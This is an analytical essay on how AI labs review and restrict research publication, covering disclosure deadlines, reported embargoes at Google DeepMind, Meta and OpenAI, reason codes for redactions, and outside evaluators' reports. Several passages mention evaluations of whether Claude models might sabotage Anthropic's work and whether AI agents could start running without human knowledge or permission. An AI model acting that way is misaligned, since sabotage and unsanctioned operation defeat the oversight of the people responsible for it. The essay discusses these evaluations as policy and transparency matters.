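The deadline matters most when the flaw is in the lab's own product, because the lab both needs time to fix it and, as the employer, can refuse publication. A product team could delay the paper by giving the fix a low priority. The 90 days should start when the team receives the report, and someone outside that team should decide on any extension.

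In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain that different DNA-screening programs often share the same weakness, partly because of problems in the public data they all use. Warning only one maker would leave the others exposed. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, whose members jointly define which sequences should cause concern, has already responded to more than one such discovery. It has data-sharing agreements modelled on cybersecurity practice and is setting up a permanent working group, to which an AI lab could report its next finding.

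Coordinated disclosure depends on somebody being able to fix the problem. Microsoft's team could wait for better screening software, but no company can update the human immune system in the same way. If a paper explained how to make a disease more dangerous, releasing it automatically after 90 days would be reckless. The lab should still set a date when reviewers must reconsider the paper and either release it or explain in writing why the danger remains.

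### What a specialist should be able to decide

None of these cases shows an outside specialist vetoing a paper. Experts advised Google DeepMind on AlphaFold 3, and Microsoft's authors heard conflicting advice before making their own decision. IBBIS makes binding decisions, but only about access to material withheld from a published paper.

Specialists know more about the hazard than anyone else in the process, which is a reason to give them more power than this. However, they may know little about what machine-learning researchers would gain from the paper, and, like legal staff, they have an incentive to hold papers back. Each added veto also makes a block more likely. In the earlier voting model, two specialists, each holding a veto, would block the moderately beneficial paper 52% of the time.

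For most papers, a specialist should advise and be able to hold the paper until the council meets. The specialist should place a hold only because of a hazard, and should identify the passages that cause concern. The hold should expire if the council misses its deadline. For the rare paper that could contribute to mass deaths, the hold should last until a named person overrules it in writing. Reputation, commercial value and scientific quality are outside the specialist's job, so objections about them should count as ordinary comments.

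When specialists disagree, the lab first needs to know what they disagree about. Some disputes are about facts, which someone may be able to test safely. For example, Horvitz and Wittmann could settle whether the screening software would catch the rewritten sequences because the manufacturers could run them through it. Later laboratory work tested whether AI-designed versions of harmless proteins would function. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues report that the results were fairly reassuring, because the design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and evade the updated software.

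The dispute over Microsoft's paper was mostly about whether better defences were worth the risk of helping an attacker. Experts could disagree about that even if they agreed on what the data contained, so a third biologist would only have added another opinion. The council should make that judgement by vote, after hearing both specialists. If a factual dispute needs a third specialist, the lab should have named that person in advance, because a manager who has read the first two opinions can easily pick someone who will agree with the one the manager prefers.

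Authors should normally see the advice in full. They already know the dangerous method, so showing them an objection to it rarely spreads dangerous information, and they can often correct a specialist who has misunderstood the experiment. If advisers fear pressure from colleagues, the lab can withhold the advisers' names and give only their fields.

Sometimes an expert's advice is more dangerous than the paper. A biologist might explain that the method would fail as written and then describe the change that would make it work. The author does not need to know that change to answer the objection. The lab should give the author the conclusion and the passages to cut, say that it has left something out, and let the council read what was withheld.

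## How Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI tightened control from 2025

In 2025 journalists reported new limits on publishing at three large AI labs, few of which had much to do with public safety. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta described rules meant to keep useful ideas from competitors. Google DeepMind staff also said the lab had held back papers that made its products look weak. People close to OpenAI described a growing reluctance to publish bad news about AI and the economy.

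Most of the evidence in this section comes from three original reports: the Financial Times on Google DeepMind in April, the technology news site The Information on Meta in October, and Wired on OpenAI in December. All three relied heavily on anonymous sources. Dozens of other outlets repeated the stories, so several articles about the same embargo usually rest on a single report. A few researchers have spoken under their own names, and each company has replied. None of the coverage discussed here identifies who gained the power to refuse a paper.

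| Lab | Reported change | Who can stop a paper | Reported ground | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers; several approvals | Several approvers, not identified | Commercial and reputational | Anonymous staff; one named researcher on approval in general; the company confirms a change of policy |
| Meta | Extra review for its FAIR research division | Not identified | Commercial | Anonymous sources; the company denies preventing publication |
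| OpenAI | More caution about unfavourable economic findings | Not identified | Reputational | Anonymous sources; an executive's memo; the company denies suppressing research |

### Google DeepMind's embargo

The Financial Times reported on 1 April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and now required researchers to get several approvals before publishing, according to Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the embargo covered "strategically sensitive" papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like).

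The coverage does not explain who decides that a paper is strategic, although that decision determines whether the paper gets an ordinary review or waits half a year. The outlets also differ on the length of the wait. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports embargoes of "up to" six months, while others report a flat six months. A fixed delay holds a paper for the full six months even if its secret will be worthless after one. If six months is a maximum, someone has to choose the length for each paper, which gives the author another decision to dispute.

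The scientists said that the company had stopped some papers altogether. According to ITdaily, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that made it look bad. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, reportedly because publishing a rival's vulnerabilities might look hostile. That is a concern about reputation, although the same paper could easily have raised a real question about helping attackers.

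A six-month delay suits many commercial secrets. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper "for general use now". Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and nearly all of today's language models, including those of Google's competitors, are based on the design it described. A company would understandably not want to give its competitors that kind of help again. But the same delay would do much more damage to a paper that compares Gemini with its rivals. Labs replace their models every few months, so by the time the embargo ended, the comparison would describe products that few people still used.

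Outside critics sometimes read the report too broadly. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. She may be right, but the embargo reportedly applies to strategic work on generative AI, which might well exclude a protein-structure program. DeepMind had also restricted the code of AlphaFold 3 a year before anyone reported the embargo.

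Nolan reports that the company said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider research community. The company thus confirmed a change of policy, but in the reply as these outlets relay it, it neither confirmed nor disputed the six months or the blocked papers. Those details depend on the anonymous scientists. Seven people is a respectable number for a story of this kind, but they could have been describing the same few incidents, and former employees with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones.

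Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, mentioned a safety argument for some of this secrecy in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. If labs are racing each other, spreading methods for building stronger AI could make the race more dangerous, so a company might reasonably keep those methods secret. Shah was "fairly uncertain" about this and did not offer it as the reason for the embargo. Still, a paper on a new training method could face the same restriction on either commercial or safety grounds, and its author would struggle to tell which had decided the case.

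### Two researchers who gave their names

Nicholas Carlini, the security researcher who led the 2024 study that extracted part of OpenAI's models, announced on 5 March 2025, almost four weeks before the Financial Times story, that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, to the point where he could no longer do the work he thought most important.

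Carlini traced the problem to two disagreements with DeepMind's leadership. He believes that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field still has so much to learn. He also thinks scientific papers should be written for scientists, without promotional exaggeration or legal hedging. This second disagreement is about edits, which can leave an approved paper vaguer than the findings it reports. Counting blocked papers would not reveal such changes.

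In his post, Carlini praised his colleagues and immediate managers and criticized only the leadership. He left out specifics, including which papers ran into trouble and who objected, because he saw no compelling public interest in airing internal complaints. He also did not mention an embargo. The post therefore supports the general claim that approval had become harder, and suggests that this began well before 2025, but it cannot confirm the specific rules the Financial Times described.

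Carlini wrote that he had managed to publish at DeepMind only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". Outsiders who judged the review by his steady stream of papers, some of them awkward for large companies, would have concluded that it was working well. A less established researcher facing the same objections might have given up.

He was moving to Anthropic, a competitor, so he had some reason to prefer its approach. By his account, Anthropic treats safety work as research to publish but keeps private how it trains its best models and designs its products. He spent more than twenty hours questioning people there, from founders to junior researchers, and their answers were consistent. But he acknowledged he had received special assurances that others might not get, and he did not trust the company completely.

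A few weeks earlier, Shah had described DeepMind much more favourably in the recruitment post *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (2025). Asked whether bureaucracy stifled the safety team, Shah conceded that it "sometimes tries to block things for silly reasons", but said the team then escalated anything important until it got the right decision. This caused delays, but researchers could work on other projects in the meantime, and each researcher seldom ran into this problem. Shah also did a rough count of AGI safety papers and found that DeepMind and Anthropic had produced similar numbers in 2023 and 2024, although Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team.

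Shah was recruiting, and was writing about bureaucracy in general rather than publication review. The paper count also ends before the reported embargo began. Farquhar and Shah (2026) partly fill that gap in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, where they told applicants that the earlier answers to common reservations "mostly" still held. The team's leaders probably wouldn't have written that if the new rules had badly hurt its work, because applicants could ask staff about it at interview.

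The two accounts are compatible. Carlini studied attacks on AI products, which can embarrass a company and its customers, while much of the AGI safety team's work concerns future systems and does not threaten sales. Both researchers also describe getting past objections by pushing. Shah could escalate because he led a team, and Carlini could ignore the rules or leave because he had an exceptional reputation. We can't tell from either account how a junior researcher with an inconvenient result would fare.

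Few such researchers are likely to come forward. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees in London were protesting in November 2026 against contract clauses restricting what they could say in public. The disputed clauses ban criticism for life. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google answered that it does not hold former employees to the ban and now gives new staff a different contract, but researchers want the old agreements changed too. A clause can discourage people from speaking even if the company never enforces it, because they can't be sure of that in advance. The scarcity of named complaints is therefore poor evidence that researchers are content, though it doesn't make the anonymous complaints any more accurate.

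### Meta's extra review

Meta's research division, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), had released much of its work for free for over a decade, including PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for AI research. In October 2025, The Information reported that FAIR's projects now had to pass a stricter internal review before release. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, the report cited six people familiar with the matter, and some employees felt that the change limited their scientific freedom.

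Meta introduced the check because it wanted FAIR's scientists to put more effort into products and less into publishing results that other companies could use, according to heise online's *FAIR*. By contrast, the review Facebook described in 2016 mainly protected the people its researchers studied. Neither outlet explains who carries out the new check, how long it takes, or whether reviewers can refuse a paper or only ask for changes.

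A Meta spokesperson denied part of the story, saying "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". That could be true even if everything the six people said is also true. An extra review can make researchers miss a conference deadline or discourage them from submitting without blocking any paper. The denial would be more informative if Meta had said how many papers the new reviewers had delayed or changed.

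Most attention went to Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder and Meta's chief AI scientist, who had reportedly considered resigning in September. heise online suggests this was because he was upset about the new publishing requirements, while The Decoder reports that it was partly because Meta had appointed Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, as chief scientist of its new superintelligence labs. LeCun also had a long-standing scientific disagreement with Meta, which was spending heavily on language models that he doubted would lead to human-level intelligence. Neither article quotes him on the publication rules.

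LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to found a company that would pursue his own line of research. Meta had bet on a theory of intelligence opposed to his and had put a newcomer in a rival scientific post. Those were probably reason enough to leave, though his departure is sometimes described as a protest against the review. Joëlle Pineau, who had run Meta's AI research, left in April 2025, about six months before the reported change, and heise online could not establish why she left.

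### OpenAI's economic research

Complaints about publishing at OpenAI predate 2025. When Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024, he wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's writing "from so many different angles", that he could not easily publish on everything he cared about. He said the limits had become "too much" for him.

News coverage made this sound more like an accusation. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that Brundage had described increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* presented him as a former employee who found the research review too harsh. Both left out that he had helped write the policies and thought it fair for companies to have some. Brundage also said he left because he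 wanted to be less biased and felt he had finished much of what he came to do, and he could not say which reason mattered most. He complained more about the number of reviewers than about the severity of any one of them, as one would expect if several departments can each hold up a paper.

Brundage's departure also led OpenAI to move its economic research team, which had until recently belonged to the group he led, under the company's first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji. According to a December 2025 Wired article, as relayed by Gizmodo, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a former political adviser known for damage control.

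Wired reported that OpenAI had grown more "guarded" about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs. Four anonymous sources said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economics team. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes the article as saying that one of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research. He later joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

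Cunningham is named, but his account reached the public second-hand. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Wired learned of the message from sources familiar with the situation, and Cunningham declined to comment. Some retellings went well beyond the quoted words. Landymore wrote in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that Cunningham compared the team to a propaganda arm, and the headline attributes to Cunningham a claim that is not in the quotation.

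The best evidence is a message to staff from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, which Wired obtained. Soon after Cunningham left, Kwon wrote that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. He did not object to discussing those subjects, but he argued that OpenAI must take responsibility for outcomes because it is "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world".

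Kwon's position has some merit. A company that forecasts mass unemployment while selling the product responsible can expect to be asked what it is doing about the problem. Applying the principle to individual papers, however, could do real harm. An economist may be able to measure how many translators have lost work, but no one on a small research team can find them new jobs, so a paper that has to wait for a solution might never be published. In the quoted passages, Kwon, a senior executive, answered a complaint about publishing by describing what OpenAI owed the world beyond research. The passages do not show that OpenAI adopted a rule requiring solutions before publication.

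The economists' reporting line leads to Lehane, whose job is to manage how governments and the public see OpenAI. Their work can make that job much harder. A manager in that position can influence research through budgets, hiring and the choice of projects, without reading a draft. That is a good reason to worry about the arrangement, but none of the coverage reports that Lehane reviewed or stopped a paper.

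OpenAI denied the allegation. Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, told Wired that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team produced rigorous analysis, including of "where societal impacts or disruptions may arise", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). The team's growth does not rule out selective publication. Its favourable results under Chatterji include a report that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. An economist who had worked with OpenAI told Wired anonymously that the company increasingly published work that flattered its technology. An unfavourable study that OpenAI had either released or refused to release would settle the dispute, but the accounts of Wired's report do not identify one.

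### Review of outside economists

In June 2026 OpenAI extended its control over economic publications to people it does not employ. The OpenAI Economic Research Exchange invites outside researchers to study the effects of AI using the company's usage data. OpenAI (2026) offers each project a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for an assistant, which would come to $115,000 over a year. The researchers work under a confidentiality agreement and must share interim findings with OpenAI's economists.

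OpenAI's suggested topics include which occupations face displacement, who fails to benefit from AI, and whether the technology concentrates market power. These topics are evidence against the idea that the company avoids bad news. OpenAI also promises researchers independence in designing and analysing their studies, and requires them or their assistants to do the hands-on analysis.

Researchers must coordinate publication "through the agreed OpenAI review path", which is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". OpenAI has a strong claim to check privacy, since the data concern its customers, and a similar claim to check legal compliance. "Appropriate context" is much vaguer. A reviewer could use it to ask for a missing caveat, or to insist that a finding about lost jobs appear beside a paragraph on new ones. In the announcement, OpenAI does not say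 who reviews the papers, how long they may take, or whether a researcher can publish over an objection.

A project can also finish without the public learning anything. Each project must produce at least one written output, but a memo is enough. If OpenAI and a researcher could not agree on the wording of a paper, a memo to the company would apparently meet that requirement.

The announced terms are described as preliminary, and the signed agreements may be more precise. An outside economist can demand precise terms more easily than an employee can, because a university pays the economist's salary and the economist can refuse the project. The best time to negotiate is before the work starts, because by the end of the analysis the economist has spent months on a paper that may be worth little without the data OpenAI controls.

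### Did the rules drive researchers away?

According to ITdaily, one anonymous scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and others said the restrictions were a direct reason for leaving. This is plausible, because researchers use publications to prove their ability to future employers. In August 2026, figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, seemed to support these accounts on a larger scale.

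Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan reports that in the second quarter of 2023 Google DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left, and that by the third quarter of 2026 the ratio had fallen to about two to one. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki's data show no steeper regional drop for any major lab. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have made DeepMind less appealing.

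The figures show at most a loose coincidence in time between the fall in the ratio and the embargo. The first ratio comes from 2023, two years before the Financial Times report, and Nolan gives no ratio for the period in between, so most of the fall could have happened before the embargo existed. The starting point is also odd, because Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind that same spring. If Zeki counted any of Brain's staff as new arrivals, the early ratio would be too high.

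The ratio of hires to departures can also fall because a lab hires fewer people, even if no more of them leave. A lab that hires 120 people and loses ten has a ratio of twelve to one. If it hires only 20 the next year and again loses ten, the ratio falls to two to one. DeepMind's shrinking share of European hires could likewise reflect faster hiring by Anthropic and Mistral, a French AI company. Zeki estimates that DeepMind's research and engineering staff has still grown by about 27% a year since 2022, though more slowly than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

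Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. At least a third therefore moved to companies that had reportedly tightened their own publication rules, so the freedom to publish was probably not their main reason for leaving. Another 25% went to Anthropic, which fits Carlini's reasons for moving there, but the shares Anthropic was offering ahead of a stock market listing may also have attracted them.

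Zeki reported a net loss of specialists in language models and related systems, the area that the embargo covers. They made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. But the two groups differ in size, so these percentages don't show whether the number of specialists fell. If DeepMind hired two people for every one who left, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost, and their number may have grown even as their share of the staff fell. DeepMind made gains in robotics and in machine learning for science, where the embargo presumably matters less, but it was also expanding in those fields.

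Thirteen of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind. The paper came out in 2021, so that is roughly 11% a year. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, notes that DeepMind had also moved most of the original authors to other projects in the year before July 2026. A scientist who joined to study proteins might resent being moved to Gemini even if the company let people publish freely.

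Staff mostly gave other explanations for the departures. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of generous offers from rivals, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance of shares in companies about to go public. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, also reports exhaustion, including one engineer's account of a long run of 60-hour weeks, and anger over Google's contract with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over that contract in June 2026. Nobody quoted in the article mentioned publication rules.

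A former engineer came closest to connecting the two. He or she told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Stricter review and product work came from the same change of priorities, so people who disliked one probably disliked the other, and departures alone don't show which one led people to leave.

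Zeki's data might allow a better test, because it records what people specialise in. The test could compare departure rates before and after April 2025 for generative-AI researchers and for similar colleagues in fields outside the embargo. Rivals' pay offers would still complicate the result, since they were highest in generative AI. The test would therefore also need to include generative-AI researchers at a lab whose publication rules had not changed. It would still miss people who read about the embargo and never applied.

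## Separating commercial secrecy from hazard grounds

How an author can respond to a refusal depends on whether the reviewers were worried about criminals or competitors using the paper. If they were worried about criminals, the author can cut the dangerous passage or show that a textbook already contains it. For competitors, it makes more sense to ask how long the secret will be worth keeping. An author who is told only that the paper raises "safety concerns" can't do either.

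### Why the grounds get mixed

The same passage can be both a trade secret and a hazard. In October 2025 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 models might sabotage the company's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the redacted details included how the company filters its training data and trains its models. A description of a data filter could help a competitor build one and show an attacker what the filter misses. Anthropic gave two reasons for the redactions as a whole, misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR agreed that the material fell into those categories, but the only harm it spelled out was the benefit to competitors.

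Withholding a method to protect the public also looks more responsible than withholding it to protect sales. A safety claim is harder to challenge, too, because the person making it can refuse to give details by saying they are dangerous. A reviewer doesn't have to lie to benefit from this, since someone who honestly has both reasons for an objection will naturally mention the better-sounding one. Outsiders sometimes supply the safety reason themselves, as *Nature*'s editor-in-chief apparently did over the missing AlphaFold 3 code.

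Mixing commercial and hazard grounds also weakens real warnings. If researchers learn that reviewers often cite "safety" to keep a paper from competitors, they will take the word less seriously when a paper really could help someone make a weapon.

### The case that they cannot be fully separated

For some research, the commercial and hazard grounds for secrecy concern the same event. If a lab publishes a method that halves the cost of training, its rivals catch up and it loses sales. If faster progress also leaves less time to make powerful AI safe, their catching up is also a hazard. Conjecture built its secrecy policy on this idea, and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind has tentatively raised it too.

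In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that a number of researchers and company leaders now consider the risk of losing control of AI urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. A reviewer who shares this view and holds back an efficient training method is acting on a sincere safety concern, even though the company profits from the decision.

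The argument for withholding research because it would speed up other labs has no obvious limit. Almost any useful finding would help another lab go faster, so a reviewer could apply the argument to most of a year's research. It also always favors the company's commercial interests. And a lab that keeps a method secret usually continues to use it, so if that lab is already ahead, secrecy slows its followers without slowing the most advanced work.

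Secrecy can also make AI less safe. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that AI companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Researchers at these companies already read each other's papers for practical help with training and monitoring, but the papers seldom give enough detail. A lab that cuts those details to protect a product may be holding back safety work elsewhere.

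Reviewers can choose a remedy without settling whether the motive for secrecy is commercial advantage or concern about accelerating AI development. Publishing a faster training method helps competitors and speeds up development only while other developers lack the method. Both reasons for secrecy therefore weaken as others discover it, and a delay with an end date suits both. Instructions for making a weapon, by contrast, stay dangerous however many AI companies know them. A reviewer who thinks a training method should never be published is claiming a hazard beyond acceleration, and should have to explain what it is.

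### Reason codes and remedies

A reason code is a short label recorded with each objection to identify its ground. The table shows one possible scheme. It gives acceleration a separate code because neither of the usual two fits it well.

| Code | Who decides | What the decider writes down | Remedy | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A specialist, then the council | The passage, what it would let someone do, and what is already public | Redaction or restricted access | When a scheduled review finds that the danger has passed |
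| Commercial | A named person responsible for trade secrets | The secret, and how long it will give the company an advantage | Embargo | Automatically, on a fixed date |
| Acceleration | Both of the above; the council if they disagree | Which developers would gain, and why that would be harmful | Embargo | On a fixed date, unless both agree to one extension |
| Reputational | Nobody may refuse on this ground | Any factual error or unfair comparison | Correction, or a reply from the company | At once |

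When different people decide on commercial secrecy and on hazard, one ground can't be used in place of the other. The person responsible for trade secrets has no authority to call a paper dangerous, and the biologist who assesses the hazard has no say over whether it would help a competitor. The two reviews should run at the same time, each with a deadline, because otherwise the author has to wait for one and then the other.

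Giving commercial and hazard objections different remedies matters more than giving them different labels. If any objection can block a whole paper, someone who wants to suppress an embarrassing paper needs only to find one dangerous paragraph in it. When the hazard code leads only to the removal of that paragraph, the embarrassing part is still published, and a false label achieves much less. Removing a paragraph is not enough when the hazard is the paper's central idea, so a refusal of the whole paper on hazard grounds should always go to the council.

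Anthropic has already used labels of this kind, though in a risk report and not a research paper. The public version of its report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Four cited "intellectual property protection" and one cited "public safety reasons". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) checked the redactions against the full text to assess how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason was right, whether the redaction balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the hidden text mattered to any disagreement between METR and the company.

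METR mostly approved of the labels but corrected two. One passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and the safety label should also have mentioned operational security. METR could make these small corrections to the labels only because Anthropic gave a separate reason for each redaction. METR also thought that publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm and given the public little information, though the company could have released part of one.

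When the lab counts its refusals, redactions and delays by ground, it should list a paper that draws two objections under both. Otherwise, whoever fills in the form will tend to record only the more respectable one. A sudden rise in hazard refusals in a field with no new hazards would be worth investigating. But the count alone cannot detect wrong labels, because the person who applies a label usually knows more than anyone who might question it, as with government classification.

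An audit can find some of the commercial refusals that were labelled as hazard refusals. Suppose a lab refuses 30 papers on hazard grounds in a year, and ten of the refusals were really commercial. If an outsider with access to the files reads six of the 30, chosen at random, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the ten will be among them. If only three were mislabelled, the chance falls to about half. Reading six files a year is not much work for someone who already has access.

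### One invented paper

Suppose researchers at a lab find a way to train AI agents with 30% less computing power. To show that it works, they train an agent that breaks into widely used software through 12 previously unknown flaws, and their draft includes the attack code. An appendix gives the training data mix, which the lab is also using for a product due out in five months. The last page compares the new agent with the company's current product, which does worse.

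A reviewer with a general power to refuse publication could reject this draft for "safety reasons". Those reasons would apply to the attack code, but the rejection would also keep the comparison from being published.

With reason codes, the reviewers can treat each part of the draft separately. They mark the attack code as a hazard, and a security specialist removes it and has the team report the flaws to the software's makers, who get the usual 90 days to fix them. They mark the appendix as commercial, and the person responsible for trade secrets sets a six-month embargo, which ends a month after the product launch. Neither decision delays the rest of the paper.

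The training method is harder to decide on, because there would be no paper without it. The trade-secrets decider wants a year's delay. The hazard specialist points out that two university groups have published similar methods and doubts that a long delay would slow anyone down. The disagreement goes to the council, which sets a three-month delay. Someone on the product team also asks the authors to drop the comparison. No code allows that, but the product team shows that the authors tested an outdated version, so the authors rerun the test.

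The paper comes out after three months with its method and a corrected comparison. By then the makers' 90 days have also run out, so the specialist can consider releasing the attack code, publicly or to approved researchers. The appendix follows at six months. The lab adds one hazard redaction, one commercial embargo, one acceleration embargo and one failed reputational objection to its count for the year. At every step the authors had a specific reason they could answer, and they might well have persuaded the council to drop the three-month delay.

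### Redaction statements in outside evaluators' reports

No lab is known to have published records showing how a scheme like this works for employees' papers. The best-documented comparison is with outside evaluators, who use confidential information to study a company's AI systems and then want to publish their findings. METR, one such evaluator, usually discloses the terms on which companies reviewed its reports.

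METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved what non-public information could be disclosed. METR then wrote the public report, including its conclusions, and none of the companies had a right to approve it.

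The report opens with a statement that, except where METR noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge how far they can rely on the published evidence, and it reveals no secrets.

METR was unusually open about the concessions it made. Any company could leave the project without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective, and some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. It regarded the companies' comments on the draft as corrections, not approval, and made only minor edits in response.

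METR also needed to stay on good terms with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It still stood by its conclusions. Each omission may well have been harmless, but they all favoured the companies, and a redaction statement about "important" information doesn't cover them.

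A redaction statement also does not cover evidence that was never in the text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined an Anthropic report from February 2026 that contained no marked redactions. The report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had summarised without publishing, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold them. Similarly, if a manager advises an employed author to leave a result out of the first draft, the lab's records will show no redaction.

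### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters reported that the two companies had been seeking much more control than this in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. The proposals under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at the same time.

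The fear is reasonable, but an evaluator can do a lot to address it without giving up the right to publish. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and keeps a log of slips and near misses. These measures address leaks by staff, but they don't resolve a harder problem. According to another of Reuters' sources, what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what the public needs to know to judge a model's risk.

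Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The company said it could not make everything public because some information either might help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Anthropic also kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

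A company can hold such a right without using it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed on 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, under terms agreed before the announcement. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But the review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it probably contained few new secrets.

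The next publication contained many more redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. METR could share these main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

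METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't weigh it for themselves. That is a serious loss because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued that evaluators should publish enough evidence for readers to form their own views and judge whether the evaluator did a good job, while accepting that companies would need some redactions. METR's earlier investigation of a security incident at Hugging Face had described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra thought a careful reader could still interpret that investigation about as well as its authors, which is not true of the November assessment.

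The redactions do not seem to have been meant to hide bad news. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds by July, and Anthropic did not redact that finding. The company had been less open in August, according to the commentator Markus Brinsa. He writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic's public report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version added that it was plausibly higher. That caveat contains no method a competitor could copy, so commercial secrecy would be a poor reason for leaving it out.

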